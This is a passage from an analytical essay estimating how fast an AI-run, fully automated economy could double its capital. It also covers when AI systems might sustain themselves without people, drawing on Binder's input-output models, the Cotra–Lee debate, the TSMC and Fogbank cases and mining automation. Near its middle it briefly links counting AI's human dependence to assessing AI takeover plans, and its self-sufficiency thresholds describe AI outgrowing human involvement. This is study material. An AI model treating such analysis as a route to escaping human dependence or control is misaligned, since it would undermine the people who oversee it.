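The larger figures also count whole populations, including children, retired people and everyone who makes consumer goods, so they overstate the workforce an industry needs to reproduce itself.

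They would be a particularly poor guide to an industry run by AI. Stross's argument about small pools of experts depends on how long it takes to train a person, whereas a trained AI system can be copied in minutes. Stross seems to accept this. Beckstead's *Charles Stross* records Stross's view that space colonisation is feasible with radical advances in AI or mind uploading, but not without them. However, copying the experts does not shrink the plants. A system with unlimited metallurgists would still need a steelworks and enough other machinery to keep it in repair.

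## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its capital

An economy with a steelworks and all the machinery needed to keep it in repair might take a month or a decade to build a second one. Binder's 2026 series uses official records of what American industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could reproduce its capital in roughly a year. Binder assumes closure and calculates how fast the economy could grow (its von Neumann growth rate) if machines did all the work.

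### From purchases to a growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from the US government's 2017 input-output table and uses the 398 of its 402 industries whose main product also has its own entry. For each industry, he calculates the goods it uses up per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it needs to produce a dollar of output a year, and how much of that capital it must replace annually.

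As in the steel and power economy, whatever output is left after purchases and replacements enlarges the capital. With 398 industries, this balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* holds the purchases, *D* the replacements, *B* the capital and *g* is the growth rate. Binder sets household consumption and exports to zero, then finds the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. With free labour and plants running as they do now, the answer is 0.61 a year. This is a continuous rate, so the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.61, or 1.1 years.

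Many plants stand idle at night and at weekends. If they all ran day and night with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation, growth would rise to 0.85. The theoretical maximum, with every machine running every hour of the week, is 1.38. These figures assume that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however much it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, the day-and-night figure would fall by about 0.025 and the maximum by about 0.09.

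Binder cites an early success of the input-output method. In 1945 its developer, the economist Wassily Leontief, projected American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the mix of inputs each industry uses stays fairly stable for five years, but weaker evidence about an economy as different as Binder's fastest-growing one, where machinery makes up 17.1% of output instead of today's 1.1%.

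### Paying for the robots

Machine labour also has a cost, so Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry to the table. In his central case, a $30,000 robot body works almost continuously and replaces about four full-time workers. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, handles the cognitive work of about 130 workers.

The table below adds his other costs one at a time.

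| Cost added | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night | Plants run every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Robots and computing have little effect on the growth rate because they are a small part of the economy. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate with day-and-night operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the economy would still double in a year and a half.

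This test partly answers Lee's worry about worn-out elbow motors. A robot that broke ten times as often would need ten times as many replacements, but the economy wouldn't need ten times as many robots working at once, so the slowdown should be smaller than in Binder's test. However, ordinary industrial equipment lasts years, so a robot that lasted a week would be far outside the range Binder tried.

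The robot industry is a stand-in built from existing industries. Its purchases are a weighted average of four industries' purchases (40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment), and its plant is the same as a car maker's. This is a reasonable way to guess what a robot would cost, but it doesn't test Binder's assumption that the robot could do a technician's job.

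### Ore, oil and waiting

A growing economy has to mine poorer ore, so it needs more mining equipment for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* represents this by multiplying the capital that mining, oil and gas require. Doubling that capital cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.70, and multiplying it by ten cuts growth to 0.32.

Most of this loss comes from oil and gas. Even a 20-fold increase in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would cut growth only to 0.75. Binder expects a smaller increase over the first few doublings. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy five times as large would need a great deal of new copper, and ore grades would fall from about 0.5% copper today to about 0.25%. He estimates that this would double the capital needed per tonne. But below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and the energy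 needed to extract them may jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An economy that kept growing would have to switch mostly to aluminium before ore grades fell that low.

Oil is a harder limit. Building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain, so the economy couldn't grow fivefold on oil with present methods. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that industry can make liquid fuel from coal or natural gas, and Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes.

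One substitute is to electrify everything. At projected 2030 costs, and without accounting for construction lags, Binder gets growth of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The same reader thought four hours was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder also agreed with that.

These results are hard to reconcile with the headline figure. The 0.59 in the table depends on the 0.70 in the row above it, which is supposed to cover both poorer ore and the replacement of fossil fuels. But Binder's all-electric estimates are well below 0.70, so a doubling time of 1.2 years describes an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. For an economy that has stopped burning it, Binder gives doubling times closer to two years than one.

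Construction lags slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing. If the economy is growing at 0.6 a year, materials that wait six months before they become useful count as *e*^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.35, times as much input, since the economy could have grown by that factor in the meantime. Faster growth raises this factor, and a higher factor slows growth, so Binder repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the factor are consistent.

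The headline case assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders install materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to a one-year project, which is within the one to two years that most factories take today. With lags of six months for equipment and two years for structures, growth would be 0.46 even before adding the higher mining costs.

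The last row of the table depends on how much people choose to consume rather than on engineering. It uses a standard economic model of saving in which they consume about half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest. Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers replied that arms races and attempts to remake the world have no natural limit, and Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. None of this is really evidence about what the owners of such an economy would do.

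### The economy has to change its shape first

Everything so far describes an economy that already has the best mix of industries. Today's economy has many shops and offices but relatively few factories that make machine tools.

A simple model shows why the delay is modest. Suppose investors divert a share *s* of national income each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at a rate *g*. If each dollar of yearly output takes *v* dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the old economy, and so doubles total output, after

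*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)

years. With *g* = 0.6 and *v* = 3, diverting a tenth of national income gives a first doubling in about 4.9 years. Diverting a thousandth gives 12.5 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 100 adds less than eight years because the automated sector soon does most of its own investing.

Binder also models the change with 71 industries, choosing at every moment which ones to expand while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, partly because the country makes little of them at the start. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital for what they produce. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

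With plants running day and night and no construction lags, energy output first doubles in 2.4 years. Realistic lags and savings rates raise this to between four and five years. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3, because by then the mix of industries is close to ideal. With 30% reinvestment and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Scrapping offices and shops for their materials shortens the doubling time by a few months at most.

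All these cases begin when machines can already do every job. The model leaves out any period in which investors hesitate or builders are still learning to use robots. Binder thinks such delays could add time, although the economy might also have shifted towards automation and machine-making before that point.

### Older methods and shorter-lived machines

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the assumption that machines copy today's methods exactly. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Removing these, and shortening construction to the fastest times builders have achieved, gives growth of 0.88 a year with day-and-night operation.

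Binder then considers cheaper, less durable equipment. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billion-fold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of its working life. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be better. He also assumes that AI would manage ordinary plants as well as the best ones are managed, and would use more robots in place of costly process equipment. With all of these changes, growth reaches about 1.3 to 1.4.

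Old production methods can raise the growth rate further. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, so it now needs more capital per unit of output, and its von Neumann growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots are cheap, a steel mill with 50 workers and little machinery may be a better design than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder lets the model choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 goods that he considers comparable. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a growth rate of about 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His overall estimate is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling times of four to eight months.

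These gains are much less certain than the original calculation. Claude, an AI model, supplied the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built, and Binder writes that no empirical figures support them. The estimates of how easily industries can substitute workers for machinery are based on small changes in wages, but he applies them to labour that costs about 8% of today's wage.

If the economy relied on a fixed yearly delivery of vitamin parts, shorter-lived equipment would also cause it to stop growing at a smaller size.

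An engineer commenting on the same part had estimated that a machine shop with human workers could duplicate its capital in about a year. He reduced this to five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. He admitted that ovens and electric motors, among other things, don't follow this rule. Nobody has built such a shop, so his estimate is more a suggestion for another way to design the economy than a check on Binder's figures.

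### How fast could energy grow?

In his fourth instalment, Binder sets the tables aside and calculates how long a power system would take to generate the energy needed to build another one. If this *payback time* is *T* years, energy output can't grow faster than 1/*T* a year. When he models an American economy rebuilt around today's solar panels, electricity has a payback time of about 1.6 years. That alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the economy as a whole grows at only 0.48 a year.

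He then designs a much lighter system. Its panels are thin plastic film that rolls out across the ground and lasts one year. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, and aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 km. The system generates as much energy as it took to make its parts in about ten days. The doubling time is 13 days when the factories that make the parts are included, and 16 days when delays are also included. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days before delays.

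The design depends on solar cells that industry doesn't yet make at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Claude helped with the design and sized the factories. Even if every part worked as planned, the result would be a maximum growth rate for energy production, and other industries might have lower maximums. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could limit growth more because their supply chains are longer. In his model of the economy with present methods and no human workplaces, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

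### Other routes to about a year

*The AI Industrial Explosion* says its result is in line with several earlier estimates, including those in Hanson (2001), Trammell and Korinek (2023), and Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 note for Forethought. All of them assume full automation, so their agreement makes a doubling time of around a year more credible if machines can do everything, but it isn't evidence that machines can.

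Forethought considers a stock of robots and other actuators that make more of themselves. The stock grows at a constant rate if the technology stays the same, and the growth rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make. Forethought found no trustworthy data on how much robot prices fall each time the stock grows, so it looked at related industries. Recent prices are also inconclusive. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had lately fallen by 40% a year, compared with the bank's earlier forecast of 15–20%.

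The doubling rule holds only while construction lags are short. In Binder's simplest model with a lag, a stock that could grow at a rate *k* without delay grows at the rate *g* that solves

*g* = *k* × *e*^(−*gτ*)

where *τ* is the time before new capital starts to produce. With a lag of six months, *k* = 1 gives growth of 0.70 and *k* = 2 gives 1.13, an increase of about 60% instead of 100%. Each further improvement in productivity brings a smaller gain. Growth can keep accelerating at Forethought's pace only if builders also get faster.

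Growth theory explains why automation matters so much in these estimates. If every machine needs a worker, adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns. If machines can replace workers entirely, output can rise in proportion to capital, and the growth rate is

*g* = *s*/*v* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that the economy reinvests and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Reinvesting everything, with *v* = 3 and *d* = 0.05, gives growth of 0.28 and a doubling time of about two and a half years. Binder's economy grows faster, even with current plant hours, largely because it stops building houses and shops and concentrates on industries that produce more for each dollar of capital.

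Many economists doubt that automation will become complete enough for this formula to apply. In a very preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model individual tasks to study past growth in American industries. They find that automation has helped mostly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But they argue that the tasks machines still can't do are weak links that restrain the explosion in growth.

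This conflicts with Binder's prediction more than with his arithmetic. He accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be right, but argues that they amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen. He also measures physical goods instead of GDP, so his economy can double while babysitting and singing remain entirely human, but it can't double in the same way if the weak link is furnace repair. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

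### What a sector total can hide

Binder also ran the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, using tables with 45 industries. He considers the data for Ireland and the United Kingdom distorted. Among the other countries, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year). He takes this as a sign that the American result is not a fluke.

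New Zealand's value is 0.64, well above Germany's, although Germany supplies machine tools to much of the world and New Zealand imports most of its advanced machinery. The calculation measures how fast a closed economy could grow if its industries used capital and materials in the same proportions as New Zealand's. It assumes that New Zealand could make the required machines, so the ranking does not show which country is better able to reproduce its capital without outside help.

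The treatment of imports in the American table has the same effect. The table records all the goods each industry uses, both domestic and imported. Assuming a closed economy therefore means assuming that American industry makes the imported goods too, using the same inputs per dollar as the goods it already produces in the same category. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also mentions several dummy sectors that adjust for imports and have no capital figures, so the calculation apparently treats whatever they contain as requiring no capital.

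For example, suppose American steelworks buy $1 billion of machinery a year, including $5 million of a furnace sensor that only one foreign firm can make. The table records all of this machinery as a single $1 billion entry, so when the model doubles machinery, it doubles the sensors too. The model therefore gives the same growth rate whether or not American firms can make the sensor. But if steelmaking requires the sensor and imports stop, the true long-run growth rate is zero.

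Using a more detailed table can raise or lower the calculated growth rate. For the United States, Binder calculates a rate of 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398, and concludes that coarse tables understate growth. This is true when the extra detail separates industries that need a lot of capital from those that need little, because the model can then give more weight to the latter. But all 398 industries have American producers. If the sensor had its own row, there would be no American recipe to put in it, and the calculated rate would drop from about 0.6 to zero.

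The capital figures are less detailed than the 398-industry breakdown, because official statistics on equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broad industries. Each of the 398 is given the average capital needs of its broad industry. Chip making, for instance, gets the average for computer and electronics manufacturing, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world.

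Chips were the main point of disagreement in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One reader thought doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then by the fourth. More spending might not be enough to expand an industry with such complexity and long lead times. Another reader suggested that the machines that print the most advanced chips would be hard to multiply quickly, but that production of simpler chips would be much easier to expand.

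Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chip production takes only a small share of the economy's capital even if chips are very expensive, and that expanding the industry can make up for long lead times. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. His model also assumes that the research needed for AI workers is already complete and that these workers need about as much computing as a human brain. If they needed 1,000 times as much, growth could suffer badly, though he expected the cost to fall quickly.

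His reply is convincing on cost but doesn't answer the question of closure. An industry's share of capital shows how much growth slows if its products become more expensive, but not what happens if the economy cannot make one of them. Similarly, only 1% of the digging robot's mass came from outside, but that 1% included every chip it needed. The third part of the series improves the estimate of speed by giving chip making its own production time of about 90 days and adding a delay for starting up new plants, but the estimate still depends on the economy being able to build those plants.

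The transition model also depends on outside inputs through trade, which it holds at its present level while American industry grows. If an essential product comes only from abroad, its supply is a fixed yearly delivery, and growth would eventually level off unless the economy learned to make the product or do without it.

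## What people still supply: labour, repair and knowledge

Binder's growth figures assume that robots and servers can do everything workers do now. But an ordinary industrial job combines several kinds of work, and machines could take over some of them years before others. Until machines do all of them, human work remains an outside input, even if the plant has plenty of ore and spare parts.

### Five kinds of work in a wire mill

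A hypothetical mill pulls copper rod through a series of dies to make wire for motor windings. The table shows what its workers contribute, and how much of this a very capable AI could supply if it had the mill's computers, sensors and motorised controls but no robots.

| Kind of work | Example | What an AI without a body could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Routine operation | Setting the speed, loading new coils | The settings, but not the loading |
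| Repair | Replacing a worn bearing | The diagnosis and instructions |
| Handling exceptions | Dealing with a wire that has snapped and tangled | A decision about what to do, if cameras cover the machine |
| Unwritten know-how | Hearing that a die is about to fail | Perhaps most of it, after learning from recordings or trials |
| Direction | Choosing orders, suppliers and investments | Nearly all of it |

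What people still have to do depends on the mill as well as the AI. If an old machine has a handwheel instead of a motorised control, someone has to turn it even to change the speed.

Present AI systems fall short even at directing work. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), Cotra checked her January predictions. AI systems were reaching her task milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead, but real-world logistics was only roughly on schedule. She couldn't tell whether an AI could yet organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. She thought a wedding for 100 was still far off, and that weak reliability and judgement would be a serious handicap in a project of that size. The same weaknesses would probably matter in opening a wire mill, which involves considerably more suppliers than a wedding.

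*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves, and rates how hard each would be with people on site, with people helping remotely and with no people. Yamakawa concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the current level of technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably. However, the ratings are very weak evidence about the engineering, because he got them by asking chatbots to score each technology from 1 to 5.

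### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra counts AI systems as *self-sufficient* only if they and the industry that sustains them could keep multiplying indefinitely after every human had died. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence, AI systems might be able to run the whole supply chain but not meet this definition, because people still maintained the power stations and there were too few robots to take over. She expects deployment to follow capability quickly, because AI companies and chip makers would have strong reasons to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay deployment within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

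A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines three thresholds by asking what would happen to an industry's output if someone removed all the people or all the AI systems:

- **Adequacy:** machines alone can produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output.

No major industry has reached adequacy. Modern farming would lose all of its yield without people and well over 90% of it without machines. These losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

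The figures below describe the output of an invented industry. "People without AI" still have their ordinary machines.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI without people | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 120 | 5 | 90 |
| Parity | 200 | 95 | 90 |
| Supremacy | 500 | 510 | 90 |

At parity, this industry would still lose more than half its output if the people left. Parity also depends on how much people could produce without AI. If they forgot how to run the plants and their output without AI (the last column) fell from 90 to 20 units, the industry would reach parity as soon as AI could produce slightly more than 20 units alone.

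For AI production, the industry is the whole chain that makes and runs AI systems, including chip plants, their equipment suppliers and power stations. Adequacy in this chain isn't enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose machines working alone could replace 2% of their equipment a year while 10% wore out. They would be producing something, but their stock would shrink by 8% a year. To be self-sufficient, they would have to replace everything that wore out and still add to the stock. Supremacy is far beyond this, since people would then be as little use in making chips as they are to a computer playing chess.

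Nobody is likely to test for adequacy when AI systems first reach it. Cotra points out that no firm would hand a job over to AI systems that could barely do it, since the firm would do far better with people. She also expects a period in which a few people still work in parts of the AI supply chain and it is unclear whether the chain could run without them.

### How soon?

In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not within ten. A summary of her predictions in Planned Obsolescence gives it a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. In her post on the thresholds, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably need much less data to learn physical trades, so automating AI production would mainly require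 deploying them widely and building enough robots.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives two of Cotra's median dates, early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The post's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although the 2034 date also requires parity in the activities needed to win wars. Its test for parity, which compares firing everyone with going back to the AI of 2020, is similar but not identical to Cotra's.

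Cotra's dates are slightly inconsistent. In her debate with Lee, she gives a 50% chance of self-sufficiency within ten years, or by around 2036. But an industry at parity could already produce a good deal without people, so it should be self-sufficient, or nearly so, by 2032. She has warned that changing the definition of a milestone can double or triple a forecast. The four-year difference is small compared with her disagreement with Lee.

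### Ten years or fifty

Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI will arrive in 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving.

His pessimism comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects this is because of maintenance costs and thin margins. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% was very hard. For humanoid robots, he allows 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to a fleet of 100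 million or a billion.

Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. If manufacturers built 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production annually, they would have built a total of a million after about seven years, 10 million after ten and 100 million after a little over 13. At that rate, a tenfold disagreement about how many robots an AI-run industry needs changes the date when it would have enough by only about three years.

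Durability has a surprisingly small effect in this calculation too. If every robot lasted a week, the number in working order would reach 10 million about six years later than if none wore out. But this assumes that customers would keep doubling their orders for such robots. Lee argues that nobody would buy them, in which case the doubling would never begin.

The main disagreement is therefore about when robots will be good enough for sustained growth to start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider robots that could do most manual work at a fraction of a worker's cost, and expect nearly unlimited demand for them. This expectation supports Cotra's extrapolation once such robots exist, but is not evidence of when they will. Lee's typical prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few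 days.

### Hands and knobs

Whether robots are good enough depends largely on their hands. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking up an object without crushing it is hard because the grip needs exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't even have the sensors to record what a human hand feels. If so, they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. She had also heard the reply that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars do when they add lidar and radar to their cameras.

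Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining obstacle would be cost, which often falls as production grows. But if nobody could build one at any price, producing more of the existing designs might not help.

Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps with bigger knobs on the machines. This weakens his case considerably when it comes to new factories, because their designers can choose controls that such robots can use. It weakens his case less when it comes to repair, because a robot mending an old pump has to handle the pump's existing bolts.

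### The last 1%

Even if robots had better hands, firms might still leave some jobs to people, because replacing a worker completely is often a bad investment. Lee describes a specialised factory robot that does 90% of a task while a person carries boxes of parts to it. A humanoid robot could carry the boxes, but it would cost more and break more often than the specialised one. He expects firms to automate 95–99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand the arrangement. An industry could then become much more productive for years without getting any closer to adequacy.

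Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining work. She compares this with software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Physical work might follow the same pattern, although a language model can practise writing essays far more easily than a robot can practise repairing a crusher.

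The remaining tasks are also scattered. Lee mentions miners and people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them. Suppose 100,000 sites each need one hour of human work a day. If travel took no time, 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts could do it all. If the sites are too far apart to share workers, they need 100,000 people, each idle for seven hours of the shift. Counting hours of work can therefore greatly understate how much an industry depends on people.

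### What nobody wrote down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but haven't written down.

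Cotra replied that companies might already have trained AI systems on these jobs by the time people left, because automating them was profitable. Cotra's other reply was that the systems might be general enough to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Collier pressed Cotra on the suppliers further back in the chain. Training an AI to run a leading chip plant might pay well, but thousands of components come from firms with much less incentive to automate. Cotra's answer was again general-purpose robotics. If she is wrong, people could still hold the know-how for some obscure valve or seal long after AI had mastered the chip plant.

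In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra discusses the idea that AI systems for real-world jobs must encounter failures before they can learn from them, which takes time and willing test subjects. A furnace lining that cracks every few years gives an AI very few chances to learn. An AI running 1,000 furnaces would see cracks often and could apply the lessons from each furnace to the others, whereas most human operators see only the cracks in their own furnaces.

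Games give some evidence about learning on the job. Planned Obsolescence reports that in June 2026 an AI model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. In *Slay the Spire 2*, AI agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21 at a harder setting. Progress in unfamiliar games is relevant to Cotra's reply, but a player can restart a lost game immediately, while a ruined furnace takes months to rebuild.

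### Moving a chip plant and remaking a lost material

Industrial history offers more direct tests of Lee's claim. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025, saying that too few workers had the skills to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. It also sent American engineers to its Taiwanese plants for training. Production began in late 2024, and TSMC said that the share of working chips was comparable to that in Taiwan.

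TSMC transferred the know-how for advanced chips to another continent within a few years, but it did so by moving people, and the experts in Taiwan were still there to answer questions. The case supports Cotra's idea that newcomers, perhaps including AI systems, can learn from experienced workers who are still around. It doesn't show what would happen if those workers had already gone.

Fogbank, a classified material used in US nuclear warheads, comes closer to Lee's scenario. The United States stopped making it in 1989. When the country's nuclear weapons agency needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who had worked on it had left. The agency built a new plant and tried to follow the old method, but the product was faulty. Solving the problem took years and tens of millions of dollars. The old process turned out to have depended on an impurity in one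 ingredient, and modern cleaning methods removed that impurity.

The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so an AI that had watched them and learned everything they knew could have failed in the same way. One with detailed chemical measurements from every old batch might have done better.

Fogbank supports Lee's claim that equipment and documents may not be enough. But the staff recovered the process in years rather than decades, which also supports Cotra's view that capable newcomers can work things out by experiment. However, Fogbank was one material, and its makers could order chemicals and instruments from a normally working economy. A chip plant relies on hundreds of delicate steps. If an industry lost the know-how for many of them at once, researchers could investigate them in parallel, but losing one process might deprive them of the tools they needed to recover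 another.

### Hands before experts

An industry might stop needing human experts well before it stops needing manual workers. Forethought calls this stage *AI-directed human labour* and expects it to come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch them work and tell them how to improve. AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects.

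In the wire mill, an AI would diagnose the worn bearing and talk someone through replacing it. That person would not need to be an experienced technician. A general helper is much easier to find than a specialist with 20 years' experience, so the mill's remaining outside input would be easier to replace. Some know-how is physical, though. An AI can tell a beginner exactly where to weld, but the beginner has to practise before the weld will hold.

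Forethought guesses that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and a doubling from office workers moving to manual jobs, then rounds the result down from 12. The first two probably overlap, since the best-run firms also tend to have better workers. Those firms may also have better machines, which AI direction can't supply. And twice as many manual workers would produce twice as much only if there were enough equipment and materials for all of them. Even if the tenfold figure is right, the gain would come only once, because people can work only so efficiently, and continued growth would require robots.

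Cotra and Lee largely agree that this stage would come first. Lee thinks AI might be able to run a whole society by directing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra suggested an AI population might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots, while Lee thought tens of millions of people was more likely, largely because of the scattered tasks.

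### How many people does AI depend on today?

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, but says she doesn't know the real number. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, record what people and robots do at each stage, and track how the number of people changes. The total also matters for her work on AI takeover, because a plan that required only a few hundred helpers would be easier to carry out than one that required millions.

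Her estimate for present industry happens to match the tens of millions that Lee gave for a future society in which AI directs the workers. Neither of them worked through a count.

Counting the people AI depends on would require a rule for industries that also serve everyone else. Suppose a copper mine employs 1,000 people and 1% of its copper goes into AI hardware and the power lines that supply it. By its share of the copper, AI depends on ten of the miners. But ten people couldn't run the mine, so if the other 990 left, the AI industry would lose this copper too. It might then find a smaller mine with 50 workers, use recycled copper or switch to aluminium. Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. To answer that, researchers would have to check such alternatives for every essential input.

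## How automated each stage of production is today

One way to start the map that Cotra wants is to follow the supply chain from the mine to the repair shop and see where people still work. At each stage, it matters both how much the best sites can do without people and how many sites have reached that level, because the best sites can be far ahead of the rest.

### Mines

Hauling ore is the most automated job in mining. Driverless trucks navigate by satellite positioning and sensors, while software assigns them to excavators and dumping points. The number in use worldwide rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 in July 2025, according to counts by the research firm GlobalData reported in Mining Technology. More than half of them were in China.

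The 3,832 trucks would still be only 2.6% of the trucks at the world's surface mines. *Surface Mining Equipment Industry Report 2025* (2026) estimates that these mines had 240,313 major machines at the end of 2025, and that 62% of them, or about 149,000, were trucks.

The count is already out of date. By August 2026 the Chinese supplier CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 driverless trucks (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Its competitor Eacon claimed more than 3,000, according to Skillings, and Pitts reports that the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April. If nearly all of these trucks are still running, they make up about 4% of the world's mining trucks and exceed the total of nearly 5,000 that GlobalData had expected by the end of 2030. But these are mostly suppliers' own delivery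 figures, and some of the trucks work in quarries, which the world total excludes.

CiDi's chief executive says one person can supervise about 100 trucks remotely, according to Soha's *Phát hiện 1.700 xe tải không người lái*. Staffing that post day and night would take four or five people. CiDi says 14 driverless electric trucks have cut the labour cost of haulage by 88% at a quarry in eastern China. Haulage there still needs some human labour, and it is only one part of quarrying. People still operate most of the excavators that load the trucks, and mechanics repair both the trucks and the excavators. CiDi is still developing robots to drill rock and carry explosives.

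Trains can haul ore long distances without a driver. Rio Tinto runs about 200 locomotives on 1,700 km of track in Western Australia, between 16 mines and four port terminals. The average round trip takes about 40 hours. Staff in Perth watch the trains through cameras, and Rio Tinto says it no longer has to drive crews almost 1.5 million km a year to and from trains in mid-journey. This is a large commercial railway, so it provides much stronger evidence than a trial would. But it's a private line with one main cargo, and people still maintain the track and locomotives.

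### Refineries, smelters and chemical plants

Chemical plants are easier to automate than most factories because liquids and gases move through pipes and don't have to be handled piece by piece. Automatic controllers have adjusted valves and temperatures for decades. Operators mostly monitor the process and take over during start-ups, faults and changes of product.

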